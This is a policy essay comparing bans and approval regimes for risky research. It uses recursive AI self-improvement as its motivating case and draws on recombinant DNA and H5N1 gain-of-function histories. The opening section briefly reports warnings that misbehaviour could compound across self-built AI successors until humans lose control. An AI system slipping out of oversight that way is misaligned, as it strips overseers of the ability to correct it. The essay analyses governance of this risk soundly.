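# Banning Dangerous AI Experiments or Permitting Them on Proof of Safety

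## What a ban and a conditional permission are, and how to compare them

A ban forbids a class of experiments, regardless of the case made for any particular one. A conditional permission allows an experiment once its proposer has met a stated safety standard. Governments, funders and scientists have used both to control research that might do severe, irreversible harm. Biologists faced the choice between them first, over recombinant DNA in the 1970s and later over laboratory-made strains of dangerous viruses. AI companies and lawmakers now face it too.

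An AI company might propose an experiment in recursive self-improvement, in which its best model designs, trains and tests a successor with no person directing the work, and the successor then does the same. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, compared this with asking an AI for a child, then asking the child for a child of its own. He pointed out that each AI might also revise the definition of "better", so later models could be very different from the original after a few generations.

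By October 2026, no company had disclosed a system that designs its own successors, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). But parts of the process already exist. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explained that this means Claude can do most of a given task from a general instruction while people supervise. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance at more than 60% that a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028, according to *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026). In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected such systems to bring their research skills to the rest of science. It also warned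 that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

Should anyone let the company run the experiment?

### The range of rules

The strictest option is a permanent ban. BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement* reports that Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. He objects to successors that escape meaningful human oversight, so even this ban would still allow much supervised work.

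A moratorium is a ban that its makers intend to be temporary. It can end on a set date or when stated exit conditions hold. Brakel (2026), policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, asked for the second sort in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. He wanted countries to press companies to limit self-improvement until researchers have done the work that would make it safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on limits to AI risk, makes the general point that each rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. If a moratorium ends on a set date, everyone knows how long it will last, but the experiment may still be dangerous when it ends. An exit condition sets how safe the experiment must be, but the wait to meet it could last forever. A date also favours those who want the ban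 to end, because their opponents must win a new decision to extend it.

The next approach is to require approval of each experiment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how a government might introduce this in steps. Companies would first notify the government of their largest training runs, then submit risk assessments before those runs, and perhaps eventually need a regulator's approval for each one, as is already required for some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call such a scheme approval regulation and model it on the US agencies that license aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors.

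At the permissive end, a company may run an experiment unless someone shows that it is harmful. Most AI research now works this way.

### Default, burden of proof and evidence

A ban with exit conditions and a strict approval rule can have almost identical wording. Suppose a law reads, "No AI system may design its successor until independent reviewers have found good evidence that people can keep control of the result." A lawyer could classify this law as either one. The two differ in what happens when the evidence is weak, who has to produce it, and whether anyone may run the experiment to get it.

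The default comes first because it can settle more cases than the evidence does. Most disputed experiments are neither plainly safe nor plainly dangerous. The National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) records that Alta Charo, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, made this point at a workshop on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. She expected many experiments to fall in a "grey zone" where informed people disagree about the balance of risk and benefit. Every experiment in that zone stops if researchers must prove that it is needed, and proceeds if the government must prove that it is unacceptable.

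The side with the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and loses if the evidence is insufficient. The burden can shift to the other side even when the facts haven't changed. Harvey Fineberg, who opened the same workshop, recalled that in 2011, after scientists had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, a federal advisory board had to make the case for restricting publication. Under a later government pause, he thought, researchers had to make the case for continuing. The virus was no more dangerous than before, but the researchers would now lose if the evidence was insufficient.

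According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, reversing the burden of proof means that proponents must show safety up to some threshold, whereas the older approach required opponents to show harm up to some threshold. Critics often read the reversed burden as a demand for certainty, which nobody could meet and which would stop all progress, but the entry calls this a misconception. The dispute is then over where to set the threshold. The entry also gives a practical reason for putting the burden on proponents: a company that must show safety has cause to investigate, while one that is free to proceed until someone shows harm may prefer not to look. AI providers also know more about their models than regulators do, a further reason that *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds in several earlier proposals. But providers stand to gain from a favourable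 answer, so requiring them to show safety achieves little unless somebody else can check their evidence.

Approval rules require a particular company to show that a particular experiment is safe enough. A company that meets the standard can expect approval, and Mark and Scher advise US regulators to spell out exactly what an AI company would be entitled to and from when. Under a ban with exit conditions, a good safety case for one experiment is not enough to get it permitted. Someone has to show that the whole class of experiments has become safe enough, and that may be no one's job. This is why Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Without the last two, a moratorium can become permanent without anyone having chosen that.

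Drug regulators let a company learn about a drug by giving it to people in stages, with a review between stages. An approval rule for AI could work the same way, letting a model redesign a small part of a small system before anything larger. A ban on the whole class of experiments rules this out, so supporters of lifting it must rely on theory and on experiments the ban doesn't cover. The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call these two ways of gaining knowledge learning by doing and learning by waiting. Learning by doing is risky because nobody can take back a dangerous technology once it has spread, while learning by waiting delays any benefits of the technology. If running the experiment is the only way to show that a self-improving system is controllable, no amount of waiting will meet the condition for lifting the ban.

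Conversely, an approval rule is in effect a ban if nobody can meet its standard. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that developers make a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting) before passing each capability threshold, but acknowledges that a watertight case for a very advanced model may be impossible to make before training.

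### A break-even model

A review can make two kinds of mistake: a false approval, which lets a dangerous experiment go ahead, and a false refusal, which stops a safe and useful one. In ordinary science, researchers take most care not to assert a link that does not exist, and accept that they will miss some real ones for a while. A regulator assessing a possible catastrophe should instead take most care not to miss a real danger, because a false approval is then far worse than a false refusal. But reviewers who turn down more proposals to avoid false approvals will usually make more false refusals too, and at some point the benefits lost will outweigh the harm prevented.

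A simple model shows where. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are dangerous, *a* the probability that reviewers wrongly approve a dangerous one, and *r* the probability that they wrongly refuse a safe one. *B* is the benefit of a safe experiment, *H* the expected harm of a dangerous one, and *c* the cost of each review. For an average proposal, the gain from review is the chance that it is safe and gets through, times *B*. The loss is the chance that it is dangerous and gets through, times *H*, plus the cost of looking. A ban that everyone obeys yields nothing and costs nothing. Review therefore does better than the ban when

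$$(1-p)(1-r)B > p\,a\,H + c$$

Suppose that 1 proposal in 100 is dangerous, reviewers refuse a fifth of the safe ones, a safe experiment is worth 1 unit, and each review costs 0.05 units. Suppose also that the expected harm from a dangerous experiment, *H*, is 1,000,000 units. If a unit is one life, a safe experiment saves one person and a dangerous one can be expected to kill a million. The expected benefit per proposal is 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, or 0.742 after subtracting the cost of review. The expected loss is 10,000 × *a*, where *a* is the share of dangerous proposals that reviewers approve. Review is therefore better than a ban only if *a* is below 0.0000742, which means that reviewers miss fewer than about 1 in 13,500 dangerous proposals.

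If *H* is 1,000 and everything else stays the same, the expected loss falls to 10 × *a*, and review does better than a ban if reviewers miss fewer than about 1 in 13.5 dangerous proposals. A panel that catches 93% of them would meet that standard. With the larger harm, the same panel would produce an expected loss of about 700 units per proposal.

| Change to the first example | Miss rate below which review does better than a ban |
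|---|---|
| None | 1 in 13,500 |
| Reviewers refuse no safe experiment (*r* = 0) | 1 in 10,600 |
| Reviewers refuse half the safe experiments (*r* = 0.5) | 1 in 22,500 |
| Safe experiments are worth ten times as much (*B* = 10) | 1 in 1,270 |
| Dangerous proposals are ten times rarer (*p* = 0.001) | 1 in 1,330 |
| Harm is a thousand times smaller (*H* = 1,000) | 1 in 13.5 |

Within this range, the result depends on how much harm a dangerous experiment would do, how common such experiments are, and how much the safe ones are worth. Whether reviewers are over-cautious hardly affects it. Two people who agree about a review panel's competence can still disagree about whether to have a ban if one thinks *H* is a thousand and the other thinks it is a million.

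The comparison should also include free permission, which means no review. With these figures, the average proposal would then do more good than harm only if *H* is below 99. Review is better than no review when *H* is 1,000, even if it catches only 3% of dangerous proposals, but worse when *H* is below about 25, even if it catches all of them.

No review panel will ever have a track record long enough to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 13,500 dangerous proposals. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a tester needs 299 clean trials to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a system below 5% when the harm in question occurs once in 100 trials. By the same arithmetic, a panel would need to receive about 40,000 dangerous proposals and correctly refuse them all. If 1 proposal in 100 were dangerous, it would have to review about four million. Confidence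 at that level has to come from understanding why an experiment is safe. US nuclear rules contain a figure of similar size. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that reactor designers must show that they expect fewer than 1 large core meltdown in 10,000 years. However, that is a rate of accidents in a machine engineers understand well, while the figure here is a rate of mistakes by people judging things that nobody has built.

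One objection is that *p*, *a* and *H* are guesses, and multiplying them makes the result look more precise than it is. An alternative from philosophy is the maximin rule, which is to ignore the probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Applied to every decision, the rule would be far too cautious. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose version the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, limits it to cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities well, people care little for gains above what the cautious option guarantees, the other options have unacceptable outcomes, and those outcomes are realistic. The successor experiment meets some of these conditions but fits the one about gains badly, since people who favour self-improving AI expect enormous gains in medicine and science and care about them a great deal. The ban's own worst case must also be tolerable,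 and it isn't if a less careful developer runs the same experiment in secret.

Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, rejects the precautionary ban more flatly. He argues that uncertainty in itself is no reason to prohibit an activity, though regulators should give weight to people's aversion to large harms and to the value of learning more before they allow a risky activity. The model is closer to Stewart than to Gardiner. In the first example, the ban results from the size of the harm relative to the reviewers' skill, and a regulator unsure of both can at least see which one to investigate.

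### What the model leaves out

A ban can wrongly allow or forbid experiments, just as a conditional permission can, but whoever drafts the ban's definition makes those errors once, at the start. Charo warned that thresholds for special treatment can take in too much or too little. Recursive self-improvement is hard to define. The Los Angeles Times found that some AI companies use the term for any use of AI feedback to improve a model, while others use it only for work that AI does with full autonomy. The broad definition would cover much of the industry's daily work, since Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase in May 2026. Under the narrow definition, a company could avoid the ban by keeping a single employee in the process to sign off on the work.

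People may also ignore the ban or move abroad. Say that a share *e* of dangerous experiments happens anyway. The ban then costs *p* × *e* × *H*, and review does better when

$$(1-p)(1-r)B > p\,(a-e)\,H + c$$

With *H* at 1,000,000, a ban-evasion rate of only 1 in 1,000 relaxes the standard reviewers must meet from 1 in 13,500 to about 1 in 930. This assumes that everyone who would evade a ban would submit to a review. If the same people would evade both, the advantage of review disappears. The comparison therefore depends on how many more researchers would evade a ban than an approval rule, and for AI that number could be large or close to zero. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, as Anthropic observes, and whoever continues while others stop could inherit the lead. But hiding a training run from a licensing office takes no more effort than hiding it under a ban.

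Permitted research can also teach lessons that reduce later risk. If the lessons from each safe experiment were worth a hundred times its direct benefit, reviewers in the first example could miss 1 dangerous proposal in 125 and still do better than a ban. But Koh and Sanguanmoo stress that restraint has its own value when a technology is irreversible, because a society that has held back can still stop if bad news arrives. Some lessons are also dangerous in themselves, and participants in the workshop on gain-of-function research repeatedly discussed whether others could use published results to make weapons.

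The estimated burden of review may be the least realistic number. It has to include delay, and a regulator that takes two years to judge a model has in effect refused it. Mark and Scher think US administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, even after Congress has passed the new law that an approval agency would need.

Nine cases, four from biology and five from AI, test how much these omissions matter. The oldest dates from the 1970s, when biologists halted some of their own experiments before anyone had shown them to be harmful.

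## Recombinant DNA in the 1970s: a pause that became graded permission

Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different sources. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to cut DNA at precise points with bacterial enzymes, join a fragment to a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that many bacteria carry) and put the result into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, a species with strains that live in the human gut. If a laboratory strain picked up a dangerous gene and escaped, it might pass the gene to other bacteria.

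The worry began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial DNA and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Two years later, participants at a conference heard about an enzyme that made joining DNA easy, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the controversy that followed, tells this history in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

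### The letter and the conference

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, to bacteria that lacked it. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid. They asked only that people think carefully before doing a third type, which would join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

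The moratorium was to last until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate methods for stopping the molecules from spreading. Berg and his co-signatories also asked NIH to form a committee to oversee hazard experiments and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile work. They had no power to enforce their requests. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

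The meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the scientists, about 150 in all, of whom about 90 were American. Alexander Capron, a law professor who spoke there, told Michigan Public (2025) that danger was the reason for the meeting, but most participants were excited about doing the work.

According to Fredrickson, the working group on DNA from higher organisms soon found that the experiments it thought hazardous were the ones eventually needed to answer questions about the risks. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted a way around this problem that became known as biological containment. Researchers could use bacteria, plasmids and viruses too feeble to survive outside the laboratory. If a hybrid could not live long enough to do harm, they would not need to know whether it was dangerous.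 One group stayed up that night and had a design for a safer virus by morning.

James Watson, who had signed the letter, now called for ending the moratorium without adopting the detailed restrictions under discussion. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Hardly any new evidence about the hazards had come in. By the last morning, though, the participants had a containment plan, and they voted overwhelmingly for a motion that read, "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Four or five people, including Watson, opposed the statement as a whole. NIH's new advisory committee met the next day and adopted it as interim rules.

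The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) kept the pause in place for three kinds of work: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria whose recombinant DNA could make something harmful.

### Containment graded by risk

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They applied to its own laboratories and to anyone it funded. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH (1976) pointed out in its announcement. Other federal agencies adopted them later.

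The guidelines combined two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where researchers worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with standard plasmids or viruses. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or its plasmid genetically, for example by making it depend on nutrients found only in the laboratory, and show in laboratory tests that it could barely survive elsewhere. EK3 required further tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

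The riskier the DNA seemed, the higher the combination a researcher needed. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists the levels for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers chop up all of an organism's DNA and insert the unsorted fragments into K-12:

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria of the lowest hazard class that naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
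| Plants, if harmless | P2 | EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, or EK2 with P4 |

Each experiment began under tight containment, but its own results could justify loosening it. Researchers who purified a single fragment of bird DNA to 99%, and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, could lower one of the two containment levels by a step. Once they had shown that a bacterial clone from a shotgun experiment was free of harmful genes, P2 and EK1 were enough.

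The burden of proof was on the researcher, but it was manageable because nobody had to prove an unknown hybrid harmless. The researcher estimated the hazard and proposed a containment level, a university committee certified the facilities, and the NIH panel that reviewed the grant checked the researcher's judgement. NIH also had to certify each EK2 or EK3 system. By January 1977 it had certified a few EK2 systems, and no one had submitted an EK3 system. Primate shotgun experiments could therefore be done only at P4 with EK2. Very few laboratories had P4 facilities, so for most researchers this permission differed little from a ban.

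Six classes of experiment remained forbidden:

- using DNA from dangerous pathogens, such as the smallpox and Lassa viruses, or from certain cancer-causing animal viruses;
- deliberately making hybrids with genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom;
- making hybrids likely to worsen a plant disease or spread it to more species;
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment;
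- giving microbes a drug resistance they are not known to acquire naturally, if this could compromise the drug's use against disease;
- growing 10 litres or more with recombinant DNA known to make harmful products, unless the committee granted an exception for work of direct benefit to society.

Singer explains that these experiments were banned because, although the best containment might well hold the organisms, the consequences would be too serious if it failed. Britain's guidelines were otherwise similar but banned no specific experiment.

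### How NIH relaxed the rules

Some reassuring evidence about K-12 already existed. Singer reports that the strain usually does not settle in a healthy gut, though it survives passing through. The remaining danger was that it would pass its plasmid to a tougher bacterium while there. The guidelines specified plasmids that cannot transfer themselves, so K-12 would have to pick up a second plasmid before it could pass on the first. When researchers looked for such transfers under conditions resembling nature, they usually could not detect them.

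Other experiments tested the hybrids themselves. *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli* (Szeto, Hamer and colleagues, 1977) reported that a plasmid carrying the plant virus's DNA, copied in *E. coli*, did not infect test plants. This result from one plant virus was weak evidence about human viruses. But in June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reached a much broader conclusion, that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

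NIH issued the first major revision of its guidelines in December 1978, lowering most containment levels and exempting the least hazardous experiments. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, writes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that NIH-funded risk-assessment experiments provided part of the scientific support for the changes. But NIH did not propose a plan for its risk-assessment programme until April 1979, almost five years after Berg and his colleagues had asked for one. The 1978 changes probably owed more to what bacteriologists already knew about K-12 than to new experiments.

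After that the rules loosened quickly. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, records that about 80% of studies used *E. coli* K-12. In January 1980 NIH reduced the physical containment required for some of these studies, and many of the researchers had to notify only a local committee. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the guidelines.

NIH lifted the prohibitions more gradually. Under the 1978 rules, certain experiments above 10 litres needed prior approval from the NIH director, and companies obtained it for large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone and interferon. In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allen Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary while keeping the list of prohibited experiments. The advisory committee's own draft that December dropped the prohibitions and only warned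 against copying toxin genes and spreading drug resistance. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a proposal by Susan Gottesman, who had chaired its working group on the revision. Her proposal, which NIH adopted in April, kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments. NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) included containment conditions for copying toxin genes, which the 1976 version had forbidden.

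### Why the evidence was cheap

To cause an epidemic, a recombinant bacterium would have to escape, survive, spread its new DNA and cause disease. Researchers could test several of these steps separately with harmless material, so they did not need to create an epidemic to learn whether one was possible. For example, they could measure how well a weakened strain survived without giving it a dangerous gene. Bacteria are also inexpensive to grow and multiply fast, so trials were small and produced results quickly. Because most laboratories used the same strain, K-12, a finding about it applied to most of the field.

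Some of the evidence on cancer came from an accidental exposure that no review committee would have approved as a test. In the 1950s, manufacturers unknowingly gave millions of people polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, the virus in Berg's original experiment. Fredrickson notes that by 1973 researchers had seen no change in the recipients' cancer rates, although a fuller search was still necessary.

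These substitutes worked because, if the Falmouth experts were right, a weak bacterium stays weak when it receives a gene or so of foreign DNA. That reasoning does not apply to experiments meant to make a pathogen more dangerous, because a weak substitute lacks the property being studied. The 1976 guidelines had treated the most dangerous pathogens separately for much the same reason.

### Criticisms and replies

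Scientists were judging their own field. During the conference, the activist group Science for the People circulated an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public could take part. The signatories were geneticists and molecular biologists, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH would be regulating research it paid for. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes this conflict of interest.

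In 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a review board studied the question. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. Talbot reports that after more than 75 hours of testimony they recommended allowing the research, essentially under NIH's rules with a few additions. NIH also widened its own committee, from 14 scientists at the start to 25 members by the end of 1978, at least six of them with expertise in areas such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Outsiders were therefore present for most of the relaxation of the rules, so the objection is stronger against Asilomar than against what followed.

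The organisers also left deliberate misuse off the agenda. Containment protects against accidents but doesn't stop someone from releasing an organism on purpose. In June 1982, NIH's committee considered a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons but decided against it because it thought the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered the matter. That is a reasonable answer for government weapons programmes, but it is less reassuring for a published technique that anyone with a laboratory could copy.

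The hardest criticism to answer is that the rules may have made little difference. In January 1977 Singer herself told California legislators that the controls were going ahead without any demonstration that hazardous organisms could result (*Testimony/California State Legislature*, 1977). By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. That record alone could mean either that containment worked or that there was little to contain. But K-12 research carried on outside the guidelines after 1981, and the National Library of Medicine counts no accidental new epidemic pathogen in three decades of recombinant DNA research. The underlying risk from K-12 was therefore almost certainly low, which in the break-even model means that the share of dangerous proposals was close to zero. The good record is much weaker evidence about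 the experiments that stayed under special review. It also doesn't show that caution was a mistake in 1974, before this evidence existed.

### The view from 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents gathered at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025). This time biological weapons were on the agenda, along with pathogen research and AI, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* warned that AI could greatly increase the danger if hostile groups turned new biotechnology into weapons.

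Agreement was harder to find than in 1975. The campaign group Biosafety Now, in *spineless again*, reported broad support for red lines around bioweapons and mirror life (hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules), but no consensus on AI. Participants instead wrote "entreaties", including some on AI combined with synthetic biology. Each needed endorsement from only 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. In 1975 nearly everyone at the meeting had backed a single statement, though that meeting was smaller and Berg had chosen the participants.

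The anniversary essay *Taking responsibility* questions whether anyone should copy the original Asilomar conference. It argues that self-regulation can secure scientists' autonomy in the short run but has ultimately led to distrust. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* observes that people still ask whether AI is having "another Asilomar moment".

### What the short ban achieved

The moratorium lasted seven months and produced very little evidence about the hazards, but it gave scientists time to agree on how to work without that evidence. Berg and his colleagues had arranged for this in their letter, which asked for a meeting early in 1975 and a committee to turn the meeting's conclusions into rules. At the opening session, Baltimore told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

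Even so, they ended the pause relying partly on weakened bacteria that did not exist yet. The safest experiments depended on these bacteria, which the *Summary Statement* said were expected "in the near future". Researchers who needed an EK2 system had to wait until NIH certified one, so they were still delayed after the moratorium ended.

A longer ban could have produced some of the missing evidence, since testing how K-12 survives requires no recombinant DNA, but the experience of handling millions of clones came only from permitted work. The larger avoidable delay probably came after the ban. In 1976 NIH promised to review its guidelines every year but set no detailed procedure for changing them, and the first major relaxation took two and a half years. The 1978 version let anyone propose a change and required the committee to consider it in public, and NIH then revised the guidelines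 about every three months.

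## Enhanced pathogens, 2011 to 2025: approval project by project

Virologists studying whether bird flu could start a pandemic could not rely on weakened organisms the way recombinant DNA researchers had. Between 2011 and 2025, the US government tried several ways of deciding which of their experiments to fund. Scientists for and against the experiments also tried to calculate the risk in advance, but their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million even though they started from the same accident records.

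### The ferret experiments

H5N1 bird flu has killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily from person to person. In 2011 two teams altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam led one team and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other. They wanted to learn whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals.

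The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication. It first recommended that the journals leave out details that could help someone misuse the work, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025). In March 2012 it reversed itself and recommended publishing revised versions of both papers in full, one by a unanimous vote and the other by 12 to 6. The board had no legal power over the journals, and it could only consider what to print because the viruses already existed.

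Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had meanwhile agreed to pause such work for 60 days, and they later extended the pause to about a year. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of NIH, set conditions for funding H5N1 experiments of this kind. One was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important condition. If a virus would never arise in nature, learning how to fight it protects people only against an escape from the laboratory that made it.

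### The 2014 pause

In 2014 US federal laboratories reported several accidents. Staff sent out live anthrax bacteria they believed were dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. None of these accidents involved enhanced viruses, but on 17 October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. NIH identified 21 affected projects, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

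The pause was to last until the government had completed "a robust and broad deliberative process" and adopted a new policy. The government could meet this procedural condition without proof that the experiments had become safer, or even agreement on how dangerous they were.

### Two calculations of the same risk

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, of the UPMC Center for Health Security, supported the pause and wanted regulators to quantify the risk. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) gave an example for transmissible, virulent flu, multiplying an infection rate, a chance of spread and a number of deaths.

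The infection rate came from US laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens and toxins between 2004 and 2010. They reported 4 infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year.

For the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak, Lipsitch and Inglesby used a range of 5% to 60%, taken from simple models. A more detailed simulation had given 10% to 20%. The probability of a pandemic per laboratory-year is then

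$$0.002 \times (0.05 \text{ to } 0.6) \approx 0.0001 \text{ to } 0.001$$

or 0.01% to 0.1%.

Past flu pandemics have infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. A greatly weakened H5N1 might kill 1% of those infected, and one as lethal as in the known human cases would kill nearly 60%. For a world population of about 7 billion, *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby, Moratorium on Research* (2015), which corrected an error in the original, gives a range of 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The expected toll is therefore between 2,000 and 1.6 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work.

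Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged that the true risk could be lower, because most such laboratories exceed the basic level 3 standard and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It could also be higher, because many countries have looser standards than the United States. Using infection data from NIH's own laboratories, they got a higher estimate of about 1 infection per 100 full-time years of work, and at least 10,000 expected deaths per full-time year.

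In January 2015, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that these records described ordinary laboratories and that his was far safer. He took the same 2,044 laboratory-years and lowered the risk estimate step by step.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections was viral, so he assumed fewer than one | 4 | US records |
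| His laboratory had 10 workers, against an average of about 34 | 3.4 | US records |
| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | About 65% efficacy against flu |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | About 80% efficacy against flu |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption |
| Exposed workers go into quarantine | 100 | Contacts fall from about 100 to one or none |
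| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |

The first five steps reduce the infection rate from about 2 per 1,000 laboratory-years to 1 per million. The other three reduce the chance of onward spread from 5–60% to 2.5–30 in a million. Fouchier concluded that a worker would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years.

His figures imply an expected one death per 20 laboratory-years, even for a virus able to kill 1.6 billion people. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figures imply 2,000 expected deaths every year. A programme that saved ten lives a year would be well worth running on his figures but indefensible on theirs.

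Fouchier also thought a 60% death rate unrealistic, because mild cases go unrecorded. But this objection affects only the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, since the bottom already assumes a 1% death rate. Most of the gap between his estimate and theirs comes from his two factors of 100, which together divide the risk by 10,000.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed almost every step of Fouchier's calculation in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*. Zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15%, barely below their original figure. Viral infections had also occurred in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and Britain, and many infections go unreported. Workers in the US records already had vaccines and drugs for many of the pathogens they handled, so Fouchier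 was partly counting the same protection twice. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought a 5- to 8-fold reduction in virus shedding was more realistic than a 100-fold one, and only if someone noticed the infection in time.

They agreed that Fouchier's extra precautions should be given some weight, but called his factor of 10 arbitrary. Accepting that factor but rejecting his other adjustments still gives an expected toll of 200 to 160,000 deaths per laboratory-year.

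More fundamentally, his method multiplies the factors together, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, but several of them depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If 1 infection in 20 goes unnoticed, quarantine cannot cut the chance of spread by more than a factor of 20, even if it works perfectly in the other 19 cases. In three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had moved dangerous material out of containment because they thought it was harmless. The people who received such material might be neither vaccinated nor under observation.

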